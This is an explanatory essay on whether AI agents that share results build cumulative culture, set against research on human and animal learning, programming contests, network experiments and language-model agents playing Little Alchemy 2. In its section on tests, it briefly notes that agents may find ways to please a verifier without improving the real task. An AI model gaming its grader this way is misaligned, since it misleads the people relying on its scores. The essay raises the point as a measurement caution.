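# Whether AI agents that share their discoveries build cumulative culture, and how they compare with human science

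## What cumulative culture is, and what independent search would produce anyway

Cumulative culture is the repeated improvement of a skill, method or product as learners copy it from others, change it and pass on the better version. The idea became prominent in the 1990s, when anthropologists and psychologists used it to contrast human culture with the traditions of other animals. Many animals learn from one another, but a sewn bark canoe or a medical textbook draws on the work of many people, most of whom never met, and hardly any of its users could have devised it alone.

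Researchers now ask whether software can build up knowledge in the same way. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to work toward a goal over many steps by writing code, running it, reading the result and trying something else. Developers often run many agents at once and give them a common channel, which is any place where they can all post and read results, such as a shared folder, a forum, a leaderboard, a code library or a preprint server. Agents that join later can then start from earlier agents' results. Some researchers say that such groups accumulate better strategies over time, as people do through culture and science. Results alone can't settle this, because a group's best score would keep rising even if the agents never read each other's posts.

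### The ratchet and its criteria

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Someone invents a primitive version of a tool or practice. A later user improves it, and others adopt the improved version, perhaps without changing it for many generations, until somebody improves it again. Like a ratchet, the group keeps each improvement, so the next learner starts from it instead of from scratch.

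Later writers used the term for rather different things. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, went through the definitions in use and drew out four core criteria, which they regard as necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. An individual or group changes its behaviour, or the thing that the behaviour produces.
2. Other individuals or groups pick up the change through social learning.
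3. The change improves performance.
4. The cycle repeats, so that one improvement follows another.

Performance here means whatever the learners want from the thing, such as sharpness in a blade or a certain look in a dress. For AI agents, it is usually the score from a verifier, which is a program or procedure that grades a proposed solution or checks that it is valid.

The criteria exclude several processes that resemble cumulative culture. One is diffusion, the spread of a known good practice to people or agents who did not have it. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no meerkat improves on the practice. A coding trick that spreads through a forum of agents and then stays the same is also diffusion. Diffusion can be very valuable without being cumulative. Fashions in first names pass from person to person and keep changing,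 but the new names don't perform better than the old ones. An agent that revises its own draft fifty times improves it step by step, but does not learn from others.

Human culture usually goes beyond this minimum. Mesoudi and Thornton list five extended criteria that they find in humans but not, so far, in other species. Later traits depend on earlier ones, as successive partial solutions to the four-colour problem in mathematics did. Lineages split, and inventors recombine parts from different lineages. Inventions acquire new uses, as iron hinges from cathedral doors did in ships' rudders. They also create new demands, as cars did for rubber tyres. Derex, in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, similarly distinguishes improving things that exploit a fixed set of natural phenomena from exploiting an ever larger number of phenomena, and attributes the diversity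 and complexity of human culture to the second. A group of agents that lowers one number on one leaderboard can satisfy all four core criteria while only improving things that exploit a fixed set of phenomena.

A stricter reading follows the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who wrote that human culture yields behaviour that no individual could invent alone. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, call this a product-focused criterion, because it depends on how good the result is. The four core criteria are process-focused and require only gradual improvement through social learning, so a group can satisfy one reading without satisfying the other.

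### Records without any learning

In independent search, agents attempt a problem without seeing each other's work, and only the best result is kept. Suppose a thousand agents each make one attempt this way, and a leaderboard shows the best score so far. That score can only stay the same or improve, and we can estimate how often it will improve.

The first attempt is a record by default. The second beats it with probability 1/2, because either of the two is equally likely to be the better one. By the same symmetry, attempt number n is the best so far with probability 1/n. The expected number of records, as *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives it, is the sum of these chances:

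1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

This sum is called the harmonic number, and for n = 1,000 it is about 7.5. The shape of the score distribution doesn't matter, which *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) describes as remarkable and well known. The attempts only need to be independent and come from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. The standard deviation is about 2.4, so a leaderboard with five or ten successive leaders would be quite ordinary.

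The timing of the records makes them misleading. On average, 2.9 of them fall among the first ten attempts, another 2.3 among the next ninety, and 2.3 more among the nine hundred after that. An observer sees quick early gains and then slower ones, as we would expect from a community that learns. The gains don't have to shrink either. If high scores thin out exponentially, the scores above any given level follow the same exponential curve, a property that *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) uses in its analysis. Each new record then beats the old one by the same amount on average, however late it comes.

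Record counts can also show that attempts were not independent. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares the number of records in a series of financial returns with the harmonic number, which is the count expected from independent draws from one distribution. For large gains, the count grows more than 2.5 standard deviations faster than expected under independence, and the book concludes that the gains are not independent. An agent leaderboard with forty successive leaders in a thousand attempts would likewise rule out independent draws from one fixed distribution. It would not establish culture, because the later agents may have run on a better model or had more computing time, or one agent may have been improving its own work.

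### What a ratchet adds

If an agent gets each step of a six-step problem right with probability 0.2, it gets all six right in one go with probability 0.2⁶, or 0.000064, and needs 15,625 attempts on average. If it can keep each step it solves and work only on the next one, each step takes five attempts on average and the whole problem takes thirty.

The two figures count slightly different things, since an attempt at the whole problem takes more work than an attempt at one step. Counting single steps in both cases does not improve the result for independent search. If the agent without a ratchet starts over at its first mistake, the figures are 19,530 steps without a ratchet and 30 with one.

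*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives a classic parallel, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who learns nothing until the door opens must try, on average, half of the 100¹⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10¹⁹. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to about 500 trials. A ratchet needs a sign like the click to show that a partial result is worth keeping. Many problems give no such sign, or give a false one that locks in a step nobody can build on.

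The thirty attempts also require no social learning, since one agent with a notebook can make them all. Suppose instead that five agents share a channel, all attempt the current step in each round, and all move on when any of them succeeds. The chance that at least one succeeds in a round is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, so the six steps take about nine rounds, or 45 attempts. The group finishes in less than a third of the time but uses half as many attempts again, because several agents often work on a step that one of them has just solved. Whether the group beats the lone agent therefore depends on whether the budget is measured in hours or in attempts.

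### Copying loss and the size of the group

In these examples a solved step passes to the next learner intact, which rarely happens among people. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how imperfect copying could lead a society of capable people to lose useful skills, as happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools, common in the older Tasmanian sites, dwindled and then disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago.

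In his model each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, and a few do better through a lucky guess or mistake. Their results follow a lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, whose peak lies a distance a below the skill of the person they copy. This a is the copying loss, what a learner loses or garbles in taking over a skill. The width of the curve, b, measures how much the learners' results differ from each other. From one generation to the next the average skill then changes by

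change in mean skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The formula comes from two steps. In a group of N, the best person is b ln N above the average, so copying the best raises everyone's target by that much. The distribution of copies then peaks a distance a below the target, but its long upper tail puts the average 0.577b above that peak. The sum in brackets is approximately the harmonic number again, because each generation in the model runs an independent search with N tries and the ratchet carries the best result over to the next.

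Skill grows when the right-hand term outweighs the loss, which requires a group larger than

critical N = e^(a/b − 0.577)

When the copying loss (a) is five times the spread (b), the exponent is 4.42 and the critical size is about 83. If b is 1, a group of 20 would lose about 1.4 units of skill per generation and a group of 1,000 would gain about 2.5. Harder skills need far more people, because each additional unit of a/b multiplies the critical size by 2.7. At a/b = 9, it is roughly 4,500. Henrich put the number of learners in Tasmania at about 800. In his illustration, a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 turns slow improvement in a complex skill into decline, while a simple skill keeps improving, but more slowly.

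Computer code changes the inputs to this model because an agent that copies a file gets every character, whereas someone learning to build a canoe has to work out from the builder's movements what matters and why. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) counts such high-fidelity sharing among the advantages machines have over people. If exact copying reduces a to zero, the critical group size falls below one, so no group would be too small to keep what it has.

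The spread, b, may fall along with the copying loss, a. Henrich points out that perfect replication makes both zero, so average skill does not change. Humans introduce variation by making mistakes when they copy, but agents that copy perfectly have to introduce it deliberately, through tweaks (small changes to a copied solution) or leaps (solutions that depart widely from the current best one). Agents that run on the same language model and read the same top entry may well think of the same changes. According to the formula, with no copying loss, a group of ten whose spread drops by half would need about 178 members to regain its former pace. Crowding, in which a group gathers around an early leader instead of exploring other directions, would reduce the spread in this way.

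Copying loss also returns when agents share something other than code. An agent that reads a forum post about a method has to rebuild the method from the description, much as a human reader does.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object mainly to the assumption in Henrich's model that everyone copies the most skilled person. Ethnographic studies suggest that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. Simulations show no link between group size and skill when learners copy a parent or whatever is most common. When learners copy at random, the link appears only within a certain range of group sizes. Vaesen and colleagues also find the Tasmanian evidence unconvincing. Bone points are the only artefact that the islanders are known to have given up, and these were easier to make than the woven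 baskets and bark canoes that they kept producing. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that weighed population size against at least one rival explanation for cultural complexity, and in six of them population size had no effect.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that Henrich's original paper already covered learners who copy their parents most of the time and the best person only occasionally. This slows change but does not alter the critical population size, and the effect vanishes only if nobody ever copies a better performer. They also argued that the relevant number is how many people share information, rather than the census population, and that several of the negative studies used populations in close contact with their neighbours. In the same issue, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) called the Tasmanian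 effect a red herring in *Reply to Henrich et al*.

The dispute over whom people copy matters less for agents than for archaeology, because agents can see who is best on a leaderboard and copy the leader with one command. People behave similarly when they can see the scores. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, 87% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer on offer. The six negative studies are a better reason for caution, since they show that a plausible formula may not hold for actual groups.

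### Five tests

The following comparisons recur in every later case, as far as the evidence allows.

- Independent agents on an equal budget. Best@k is the best result among k agents that work alone, and team@k is the result of k agents that can communicate while they work, the pair of figures that experiments on small agent teams report. The budget has to include what the team spends on reading and writing messages.

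- One agent with the whole budget. A lone agent that keeps notes has a ratchet of its own, and its progress is cumulative without being cultural. If k agents with a channel do no better than one agent with k times the budget, the gain may come from persistence alone.

- Removal of the channel. The same agents, with the same instructions and budget, work once with the channel and once without it. This isolates sharing from everything else that may differ between a team and a set of soloists, such as the prompt or the division of roles.

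- Lineages against a shuffled baseline. A lineage is the chain of earlier solutions from which a given solution was built. Long lineages look like accumulation, but chance produces them too. If every new post named one earlier post at random as its parent, the 1,001st post would sit about 7.5 links from the start on average (the harmonic number once more, since post number k turns up among its ancestors with probability 1/k). The depth of citations in a society of AI scientists therefore needs comparison with the same network after somebody has shuffled its links.

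- Performance outside the measure that the group optimized. Selection inflates scores. If a thousand solutions are equally good and the verifier adds random error, the winner will score about 3.2 standard deviations of that error above its true worth. Agents may also find ways to please the verifier that do nothing for the task behind it. New data, a different verifier or practical use can expose both problems.

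### Disputes over the controls

Researchers who study human and animal culture have argued for two decades over comparisons between groups and lone learners. One old complaint is that the two get unequal time. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* criticizes an earlier experiment in which a group of children had a puzzle box in the room for four hours, while children tested alone had at most 45 minutes with it. The obvious remedy is to give the lone learner as much time as the whole group.

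Derex and colleagues tried this with 570 students. The students played a computer game in which they combined raw materials into tools, used those to make better tools, and eventually carved totem poles for points. Some worked in chains of four, each playing for 25 minutes and leaving a record of recipes for the next. Others played in groups of two or four and could look at each other's records at any time. Some played alone, either for 50 minutes straight or in four 25-minute sessions on separate days.

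After 100 minutes of accumulated time, the loners with four sessions led the chains by 285 points on average, with a 95% interval from 147 to 423, and they also beat the groups. Yet the chains had improved from each generation to the next. The chains therefore met the process-focused definition of cumulative culture but not the product-focused one.

Derex and colleagues doubt that the comparison is fair, and do not conclude that the chains failed. Players inherited recipes rather than the tools themselves, so each had to rebuild the tools before inventing anything new. After three sessions, this took practised solo players 3.2 minutes, while newcomers at the same point in a chain needed 8.7 minutes. Members of groups also duplicated each other's work. The chance that a player's next combination was new to the group fell from 0.45 in pairs to 0.34 in groups of four. Solo players had a different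 disadvantage, because people tire in long sessions. The students who played for 50 minutes tried 210 combinations in the first half and 176 in the second. A control that gives one person as much time as a whole group also removes the limit of a single lifespan, which culture allows people to get around.

Some of these excuses are weaker for AI agents. An agent that inherits a code library can use the tools at once, and Derex and colleagues expect that giving people tools instead of recipes would narrow the gap for them too. Agents have no exact counterpart to fatigue, though their work can suffer when the record of a long run grows too long for the model to process. They can still duplicate each other's work, as the five agents did in their 45 attempts. A single agent with the whole budget is therefore a fairer control for a team of agents than a single student is for a group of students.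 A team that loses to that agent has fewer excuses, though it may still finish sooner.

A lineage can show that a discovery spread without showing that culture accumulated, as in an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues. People had to find paths through networks of rewards in which the best strategy was to accept early losses. In 15 populations of five generations each, three of the eight founding players were machines that had learned this strategy by trial and error. Another 15 populations were entirely human, and only one of their 600 people discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people kept using it through every generation. Each network was new, so they had learned a general method rather than memorized an answer. By the end, every player in the mixed populations could be traced back to a machine through a chain of chosen teachers. Although the experiment had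 a control without machines, a traced lineage and new problems, it is a case of diffusion, because the machines made one discovery and nobody improved on it. The advantage of the mixed populations also shrank, from about 405 points in the generation after the machines to 229 three generations later.

The longest-running dispute concerns homing pigeons. In 2017 the biologists Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro published an experiment in which a pigeon flew home twelve times alone and then twelve times with an inexperienced partner. They replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this until the chain reached five generations. The chains ended up with shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs that had made as many flights. Mesoudi and Thornton counted this as one of only two animal studies with evidence for all four core criteria.

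Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, produced the same pattern with simulated birds that only head roughly toward home, stay close to their partner, remember landmarks with growing precision and avoid sharp turns. They do not communicate on purpose or judge whether a route was good. At the settings most favourable to progress between generations, route efficiency (the straight-line distance divided by the distance flown) rose by 0.091 per generation when newcomers kept replacing veterans, but hardly changed for fixed pairs or birds flying alone. The veteran follows the detour it remembers, while the newcomer has no remembered route and tends to stray toward home. Because they stay together, the pair flies a slightly straighter route, and the newcomer remembers that one.

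By the criterion of repeated improvement, this is a clear positive result with controls. However, the chains' final routes were only slightly more efficient than the others. With each condition at its own best settings, efficiency reached 0.884 for the chains, 0.875 for fixed pairs and 0.863 for loners. When Dalmaijer replaced the birds' route memory with noise, the chains stopped improving between generations but finished at 0.894, better than before. Much of the accumulated improvement in the normal chains came from repairing detours that memory had preserved. Dalmaijer calls the result "cumulative route improvements" rather than cumulative culture, because the simulated birds invent nothing and only follow one another.

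Real homing pigeons may improve their routes over generations by doing little more than averaging them. *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* (Banerjee, Francisco and Kao, 2026) compared flight data with seven possible strategies, some of which required the birds to recognize the better route. All seven produced improvement over the generations, but only the simplest, in which a pair flies the average of its two routes, matched both the efficiency of the real birds and the equal influence of veteran and newcomer. Banerjee and colleagues describe averaging as a statistical ratchet, because it cancels out individual errors even though no bird knows which route is better. Earlier birds' contributions fade, however, since each newcomer contributes half of the next route and so halves the share of every earlier bird. Chains of five birds did about as well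 as a flock of two would. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that improvement alone is not sufficient evidence of cultural transmission. They add that averaging is unlikely to produce complex human inventions, which probably need selection among rare, unusual attempts.

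## People improving shared solutions: programming contests and laboratory groups

From 1998 to 2012, the software company MathWorks ran online programming contests that worked much like a leaderboard for AI agents. The organizers set a puzzle, and for a week anyone could submit programs written in MATLAB, the company's programming language. A computer scored each program, and the program's score, code and author's username then became public. Any rival could copy the code, change a line and submit the result. Prizes were things like T-shirts, so people competed mainly for reputation.

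In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) studied 19 of these contests, which had 47,967 entries in total. An average contest had 120 participants and about 2,400 entries. The puzzles were all NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows how to solve large cases exactly in a reasonable time. Contestants had to use approximations, which left room for improvement all week. The score combined how well a program did the task, how fast it ran and, with less weight, how complicated its code was. On average, the best program in a contest scored 40 times better than the first one.

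### Tweaks and leaps

Independent search would also raise the best score over time, but it would produce far fewer records than these contests did. Miu and colleagues compared 40,896 entries with the leader at the time, and 2,399 of them took the lead, or about 126 per contest. If the entries were independent draws, we would expect about eight records in a contest of that size (the harmonic number of its entry count). The entries must have built on earlier work, though it could have been each contestant's own. To rule that out, we need to know how much code passed between people.

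Miu and colleagues measured this by comparing programs line by line:

similarity = 2 × lines in common / (lines in entry 1 + lines in entry 2)

If a program of 100 lines and a program of 120 lines share 90 lines, their similarity is (2 × 90) / (100 + 120), or 0.82. Identical programs score 1, and programs that share no lines score 0. The order of the lines does not affect the score. The measure detects copied text, not copied ideas, so a contestant who understood a rival's method and rewrote it with new variable names would look original.

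Even by this strict measure, people copied a great deal. Only 3.8% of entries were at least half new lines. Two entries in the same contest shared 200 lines on average, compared with eight for entries from different contests, so the conventions of the language don't explain the overlap. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the current leader. Of the entries that took the lead, 91% had a similarity above 0.5 to the leader they displaced.

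A typical contestant copied lines of code from only about three recent entries, but those entries already contained lines from older ones. When each line is traced back to where it first appeared, the average entry drew on 49 original sources, and successful entries drew on the work of 19 different people. The contests therefore meet all four of Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria for cumulative culture, and the copying is documented.

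Miu and colleagues found that most entries were either tweaks of the current leader or leaps away from it. The table compares the two. The chances of taking the lead are calculated from the other figures, assuming that every entry was either a tweak or a leap.

| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all entries | 67–75% | 25–33% |
| Share of entries that took the lead | 94% | 6% |
| Chance of taking the lead | about 1 in 13 | about 1 in 70 to 100 |
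| Average gain when an entry took the lead (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |
| Original sources in an entry that took the lead | 64 | 36 |

A leap was therefore five to eight times less likely than a tweak to take the lead, but when it did, it improved the best score by eleven times as much. Of every 17 new leaders, 16 were tweaks, which together improved the best score by 0.0048, and one was a leap, which improved it by 0.0033. Leaps made up 6% of the new leaders but contributed around two fifths of the progress.

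On average, a submitted leap even seems to have helped the group 1.4 to 2 times as much as a submitted tweak. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 140 successful leaps whose gains varied enormously, and it ignores that a leap takes much longer to write. New approaches rarely took the lead after the first day or two, so many of the successful leaps may have come early, when large gains were easier to find. Still, the estimate suggests that the group might gain if more people attempted leaps, even though tweaking gives an individual a better chance of taking the lead.

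Some of the tweaks raised a program's score without solving the puzzle any better. The score rewarded speed and simplicity, so a contestant could take the lead by trimming someone else's program. Miu and colleagues do not separate these gains from the rest.

As each contest went on, the entries became more alike. Miu and colleagues counted the distinct lines of code in each successive 1% of entries and found that the number fell steadily. This crowding also occurs in a society of 936 AI scientists. A new approach had to compete immediately with a program that dozens of people had already polished. If it didn't win at first, others tended to ignore it, even though the same amount of polishing might have made it the better program. Contestants sometimes returned to an approach they had abandoned for another, as in a 2009 contest called Colour Bridge.

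The contests are strong evidence that later results depended on earlier ones, but they provide no evidence on whether sharing beats an equal amount of separate work. They had no control group of 120 people who couldn't see each other's code, and nobody gave one talented programmer the whole group's working time.

### Which contestants took the lead

*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) examines the 1,964 people who submitted the entries. Of these, 22% took the lead at least once. "Incurable mavericks", whose entries never resembled the leader's program, hardly ever led, and neither did "extreme conservatives", who submitted only near-copies. Most of those who led were "occasional mavericks", who usually worked from the leading program but sometimes tried something quite different.

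The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict which contestants would ever take the lead. Contestants whose average similarity to the leader was 0.1 higher had about 40% higher odds of doing so. The odds were nearly 50% higher for contestants whose range of similarity, the gap between their most and least derivative entries, was 0.1 wider.

The second of these results may partly reflect persistence rather than flexibility, because the model adjusts for average score and for the contest but not for the number of entries. People who led submitted ten times as many entries as people who didn't, and someone who submits more will usually cover a wider range. Thirty percent of contestants submitted only one entry, which gives them a range of zero. A second model, which predicted people's average score instead, gave similar results but didn't adjust for the number of entries either. The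 finding about the two extremes is more reliable, and it fits the other evidence. The people who made the big leaps usually joined in the tweaking afterwards, so the contests had no fixed division between inventors and refiners.

Reputation also mattered, even though everyone could see the scores. Later entries by other contestants resembled the entries of people who had led at some point more closely than those entries' scores would predict. The effect was about as large for people who had led only in a different contest, which suggests that prestige played a part. Within one contest, the resemblance may have another cause. A leader's weaker entries probably looked much like their winning entry, so anyone who copied the winner would seem to have copied those too. If contestants favoured familiar names, they may have missed good code by newcomers. Agents that can see usernames and past rankings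 might do the same.

### Fast and slow communication

MathWorks suspected that people could share too much too soon, so from 2004 it opened the contests with a day of "darkness", when contestants could see neither scores nor rivals' code, followed by a day of "twilight", when they learned only how their own entries ranked. It wanted people to explore for themselves before they could copy. To keep the contests comparable, Miu and colleagues mostly left these two days out of their analyses, so their results do not show whether the change led to better programs.

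A well-known simulation suggests that it might have. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) had 100 simulated agents look for good solutions to the same problem and varied who could see whose work. In this type of problem, known as an NK landscape, a solution is a string of N digits, each 0 or 1, and its score is the average of the digits' contributions. Each digit's contribution depends on its own value and the values of K other digits. Lazer and Friedman used 20 digits, each of which depended on five others, so changing one digit altered about six of the 20 contributions, raising some and lowering others.

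Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape in which the height of each point is the score of a solution. A peak is a solution that no change to a single digit can improve. If the digits do not interact (K = 0), the landscape has one peak, and anyone can reach it by improving one digit at a time. If they do interact, the landscape is rugged, with many peaks of different heights.

We can estimate the number of peaks in the extreme case, where every digit depends on all the others and scores are effectively random. Each string has 20 neighbours that differ from it by one digit. Each of these 21 strings is equally likely to score highest, so any given string has a 1/21 chance of being a peak. There are about a million possible strings, so about 50,000 are peaks. Lazer and Friedman's landscapes were less rugged, but they still had many peaks where a search could get stuck.

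In each round, an agent checked the solutions of the agents it was connected to. If any were better than its own, it copied the best one. If not, it changed one digit of its own solution at random and kept the change if the score improved.

When every agent could see every other, the best solution reached the whole group in a single round. Scores rose quickly, but all 100 agents were then searching the same 20 neighbouring strings, and once none of those was better, the group could improve no further. When the agents stood in a line and could see only the agents next to them, a good solution needed up to 99 rounds to reach everyone. In the meantime, distant agents kept improving their own solutions, some of which led to higher peaks. The line therefore scored lower than the fully connected group early on but higher in the end.

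This result depends partly on the copying rule. The philosopher Jingyi Wu adapted the model so that agents copied a neighbour who was doing better than they were, rather than the best one they could see. The group then kept a greater variety of solutions, as long as agents did not copy too often. A leaderboard that shows only the top entry encourages the kind of copying that reduces variety fastest.

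### Partly connected groups invent more

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested a similar idea on 144 students at the University of Montpellier. The students played in groups of six, and each had 72 trials to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Some remedies unlocked a new ingredient, which made better remedies possible.

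The scoring led players down one of two separate paths. The six starting ingredients belonged to two hidden families, each with ingredients worth 6, 8 and 10 points. A remedy scored the sum of its three ingredients, doubled if all three were different and halved if the remedy mixed the two families. A complete family therefore scored 2 × (6 + 8 + 10) = 48, while the best mixture scored only 28. One complete family unlocked an ingredient called A1, which led to A2 and A3. The other unlocked B1, which led to B2 and B3. Players could then go further only by combining A3 with B3.

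Each step along a path also came with a bonus of 90% of the best score from the level below. A player who had reached A2 would have scored much lower for a while if they went back to open the B path. The students' pay depended on their total score over all 72 trials, so going back would have cost them money.

In 12 of the groups, every player saw the remedies of all five other players after each trial. In the other 12, players worked in pairs and saw only their partner's remedies for the first 36 trials. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials before returning to their own.

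Six of the fully connected groups discovered A3 and four discovered B3, but none discovered both. Seven of the partly connected groups discovered both and then combined them. If the seven successes had been spread at random among the 24 groups, all seven would have been in partly connected groups about once in 440 cases.

The records of play show why. When someone found a useful new ingredient, others took it up within two trials in almost 70% of cases. In a fully connected group, this soon put all six players on the same path, and on average these groups found their best remedy after only 35 of the 72 trials. Isolated pairs also copied each other, but different pairs often took different paths, and a visitor could later combine their results. Five partly connected groups failed. In three of them, all the pairs had happened to choose the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different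 paths, but after a visit the pair that was behind switched to the more successful one.

Derex and Boyd acknowledge that they designed the game so that progress required both paths. The experiment shows how much crowding hinders progress when the best solution combines separate lines of work, but not how often real problems are like that. Copying was also nearly effortless, since players could look up any recipe they had seen. Derex and Boyd expect that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose more skills through imperfect copying, so some intermediate level of contact is probably best. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of research on animals, humans and machines, reports modelling that supports this, in which solutions become too similar when there are too many connections and nobody combines them when there are too few.

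The experiment also had no condition in which six people played alone, so it compares two ways of sharing but does not show whether either one beats independent search.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had already found the reverse in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the spot with the highest payoff. In the connected groups, each person could see the choices and earnings of three others. The arrangement of these connections varied, so information could cross some groups in fewer steps than others.

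This study did include people who explored independently, and connected groups did better than they did on average, because good locations spread from one person to the next. Groups that shared information quickly also did better than groups that shared it slowly, even though Mason and Watts had given the map a rugged landscape, which should have favoured slow communication.

Derex and Boyd attribute this to the map having no paths. A player on a low peak could try any other spot in the next round, and one lucky guess could get the whole group off that peak. In the remedy game, nobody could guess their way to A3 because they first had to find A1 and A2. Much of technology resembles the remedy game, since later inventions require earlier ones. Some optimization problems are closer to the map, and an agent that can write any program may be able to reach a very different solution in one attempt.

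The length of an experiment could matter just as much. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups were ahead at first, and the others overtook them only after the visits began at trial 36. If the experiment had ended at that point, it would have supported fast communication. Mason and Watts gave their players 15 rounds. Another difference is that Derex and Boyd changed how many people each player could see, while Mason and Watts changed only who was connected to whom.

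Later work suggests that the effect of a network's speed depends on how people use the information they receive. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which slow networks outperformed fast ones when agents copied the most successful agent they could see, but fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. Several agents have usually judged a common solution to be good, and agents who wait for a solution to become common do not all adopt the first good result.

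In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) model networks of people solving problems. In their model, slow networks do better when people use their connections only to copy, and fast networks do better when people collaborate. They also found that groups whose members only copy often do worse than the same number of people working independently. In the terms used for agent teams, team@k can fall below best@k. Agents that use a shared channel only to download the leading entry could therefore do worse than agents with no channel.

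Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested whether slow communication still wins in realistic work, where no experimenter has designed the landscape. They had data scientists compete to build better statistical models in 16 competitions, grouped into eight matched pairs. Both teams in a pair had 10 or 20 members and worked on the same problem. In one team everyone could see all the solutions, while in the other the members were arranged in a ring and each saw only the solutions of four neighbours. The ring won all eight times, which would happen by luck once in 256 tries if the two arrangements were equally good.

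People in these competitions adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Slow networks also did better in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations under a similar rule, so the two results support each other. They also suggest that slow networks might not do better in groups whose members do something cleverer than take the better of two solutions.

Members of a group can share their work at intervals instead of constantly or not at all. In an experiment described in *collective cognition*, a page of abstracts from Lazer's research, constant contact raised the average quality of people's solutions but lowered the quality of the best one, because people explored less. Contact at intervals kept the benefits and avoided most of this decline. MathWorks's day of darkness and Derex and Boyd's late visits both follow this pattern. People who run groups of agents can also create variety by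 giving the agents different starting directions, as Anthropic did with Claude agents.

### Language models playing Little Alchemy 2

In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) used AI agents to repeat the comparison between fully and partly connected groups. The agents played a text version of Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. The game begins with air, earth, fire and water, and contains 720 items. As in the remedy game, many items require others from separate paths.

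The researchers first tested single agents, which used either GPT-3.5 turbo, an OpenAI model, or Llama 2, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5 turbo clearly used knowledge about the world. Given a handful of items and a target it could make in one step, it succeeded 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time when the researchers replaced the items' names with random letters. It did much worse when the target required two steps.

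In the open-ended game, with no target and 200 attempts to discover as much as possible, GPT-3.5 turbo did no better than a program that combined items at random. Llama 2 kept repeating itself and made only about six items. The best player was a program that always chose the item with the most possible uses, but it could look up the game's rules.

The group experiments used six GPT-3.5 turbo agents. In one arrangement, each agent's prompt listed every combination the other five had tried and whether it had worked. In the other, the agents worked in pairs and occasionally visited another pair for 50 steps. The second arrangement resembles Derex and Boyd's design, except that visits happened at random and could begin at any time.

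Both arrangements produced the same result when the agents had only these lists to go on. After one agent made a new item, its neighbours took many steps to make it too, and this delay grew as the game went on. The delay was longer in the fully connected groups, perhaps because there was more to catch up on or because the prompts had become too long for the model to handle well. The students in Montpellier, by contrast, usually took up a useful discovery within two trials.

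Nisioti and colleagues then added a rule that placed every new item directly in the neighbours' inventories, which reduced copying loss to zero. With this rule, partly connected groups made more items than fully connected ones, and groups did better than single agents. In the abstract, they present this as agreeing with earlier studies of humans. But the effect appeared only once the researchers did the copying for the agents. Groups of random players showed it too, so it seems to come from the structure of the game and the copying rule more than from anything specific to language models.

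The advantage over single agents is also less impressive because the groups had more attempts. Each agent had 200 steps, so a group of six made up to 1,200 attempts while a single agent made 200. A fair comparison would be with one agent that had 1,200 steps, or with six agents that worked separately and whose discoveries were pooled at the end. The researchers ran each setting ten times and did not check whether the models had memorized solutions to the game from their training data.

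GPT-3.5 turbo is now several generations old, and its poor exploration and slow copying may not carry over to current models. Nisioti and colleagues suggested that studies of this kind might need larger models. The point about copying is more likely to still apply. Researchers need to check that agents use what they receive before asking how to connect them, because an agent that ignores its neighbours will perform the same in any network.

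*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses Little Alchemy 2 with simulated players that approximate human decisions. It replaces the earlier fixed network with a program that selects what to pass on based on the group's current state, so sharing can increase or decrease during the game. Players can use someone else's item in their next combination, but they keep only what they make themselves. The group's score is the number of different items its players have discovered, so copying raises the score only when it leads to something new.

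## How human science and industry spread good practice, and where breakthroughs come from

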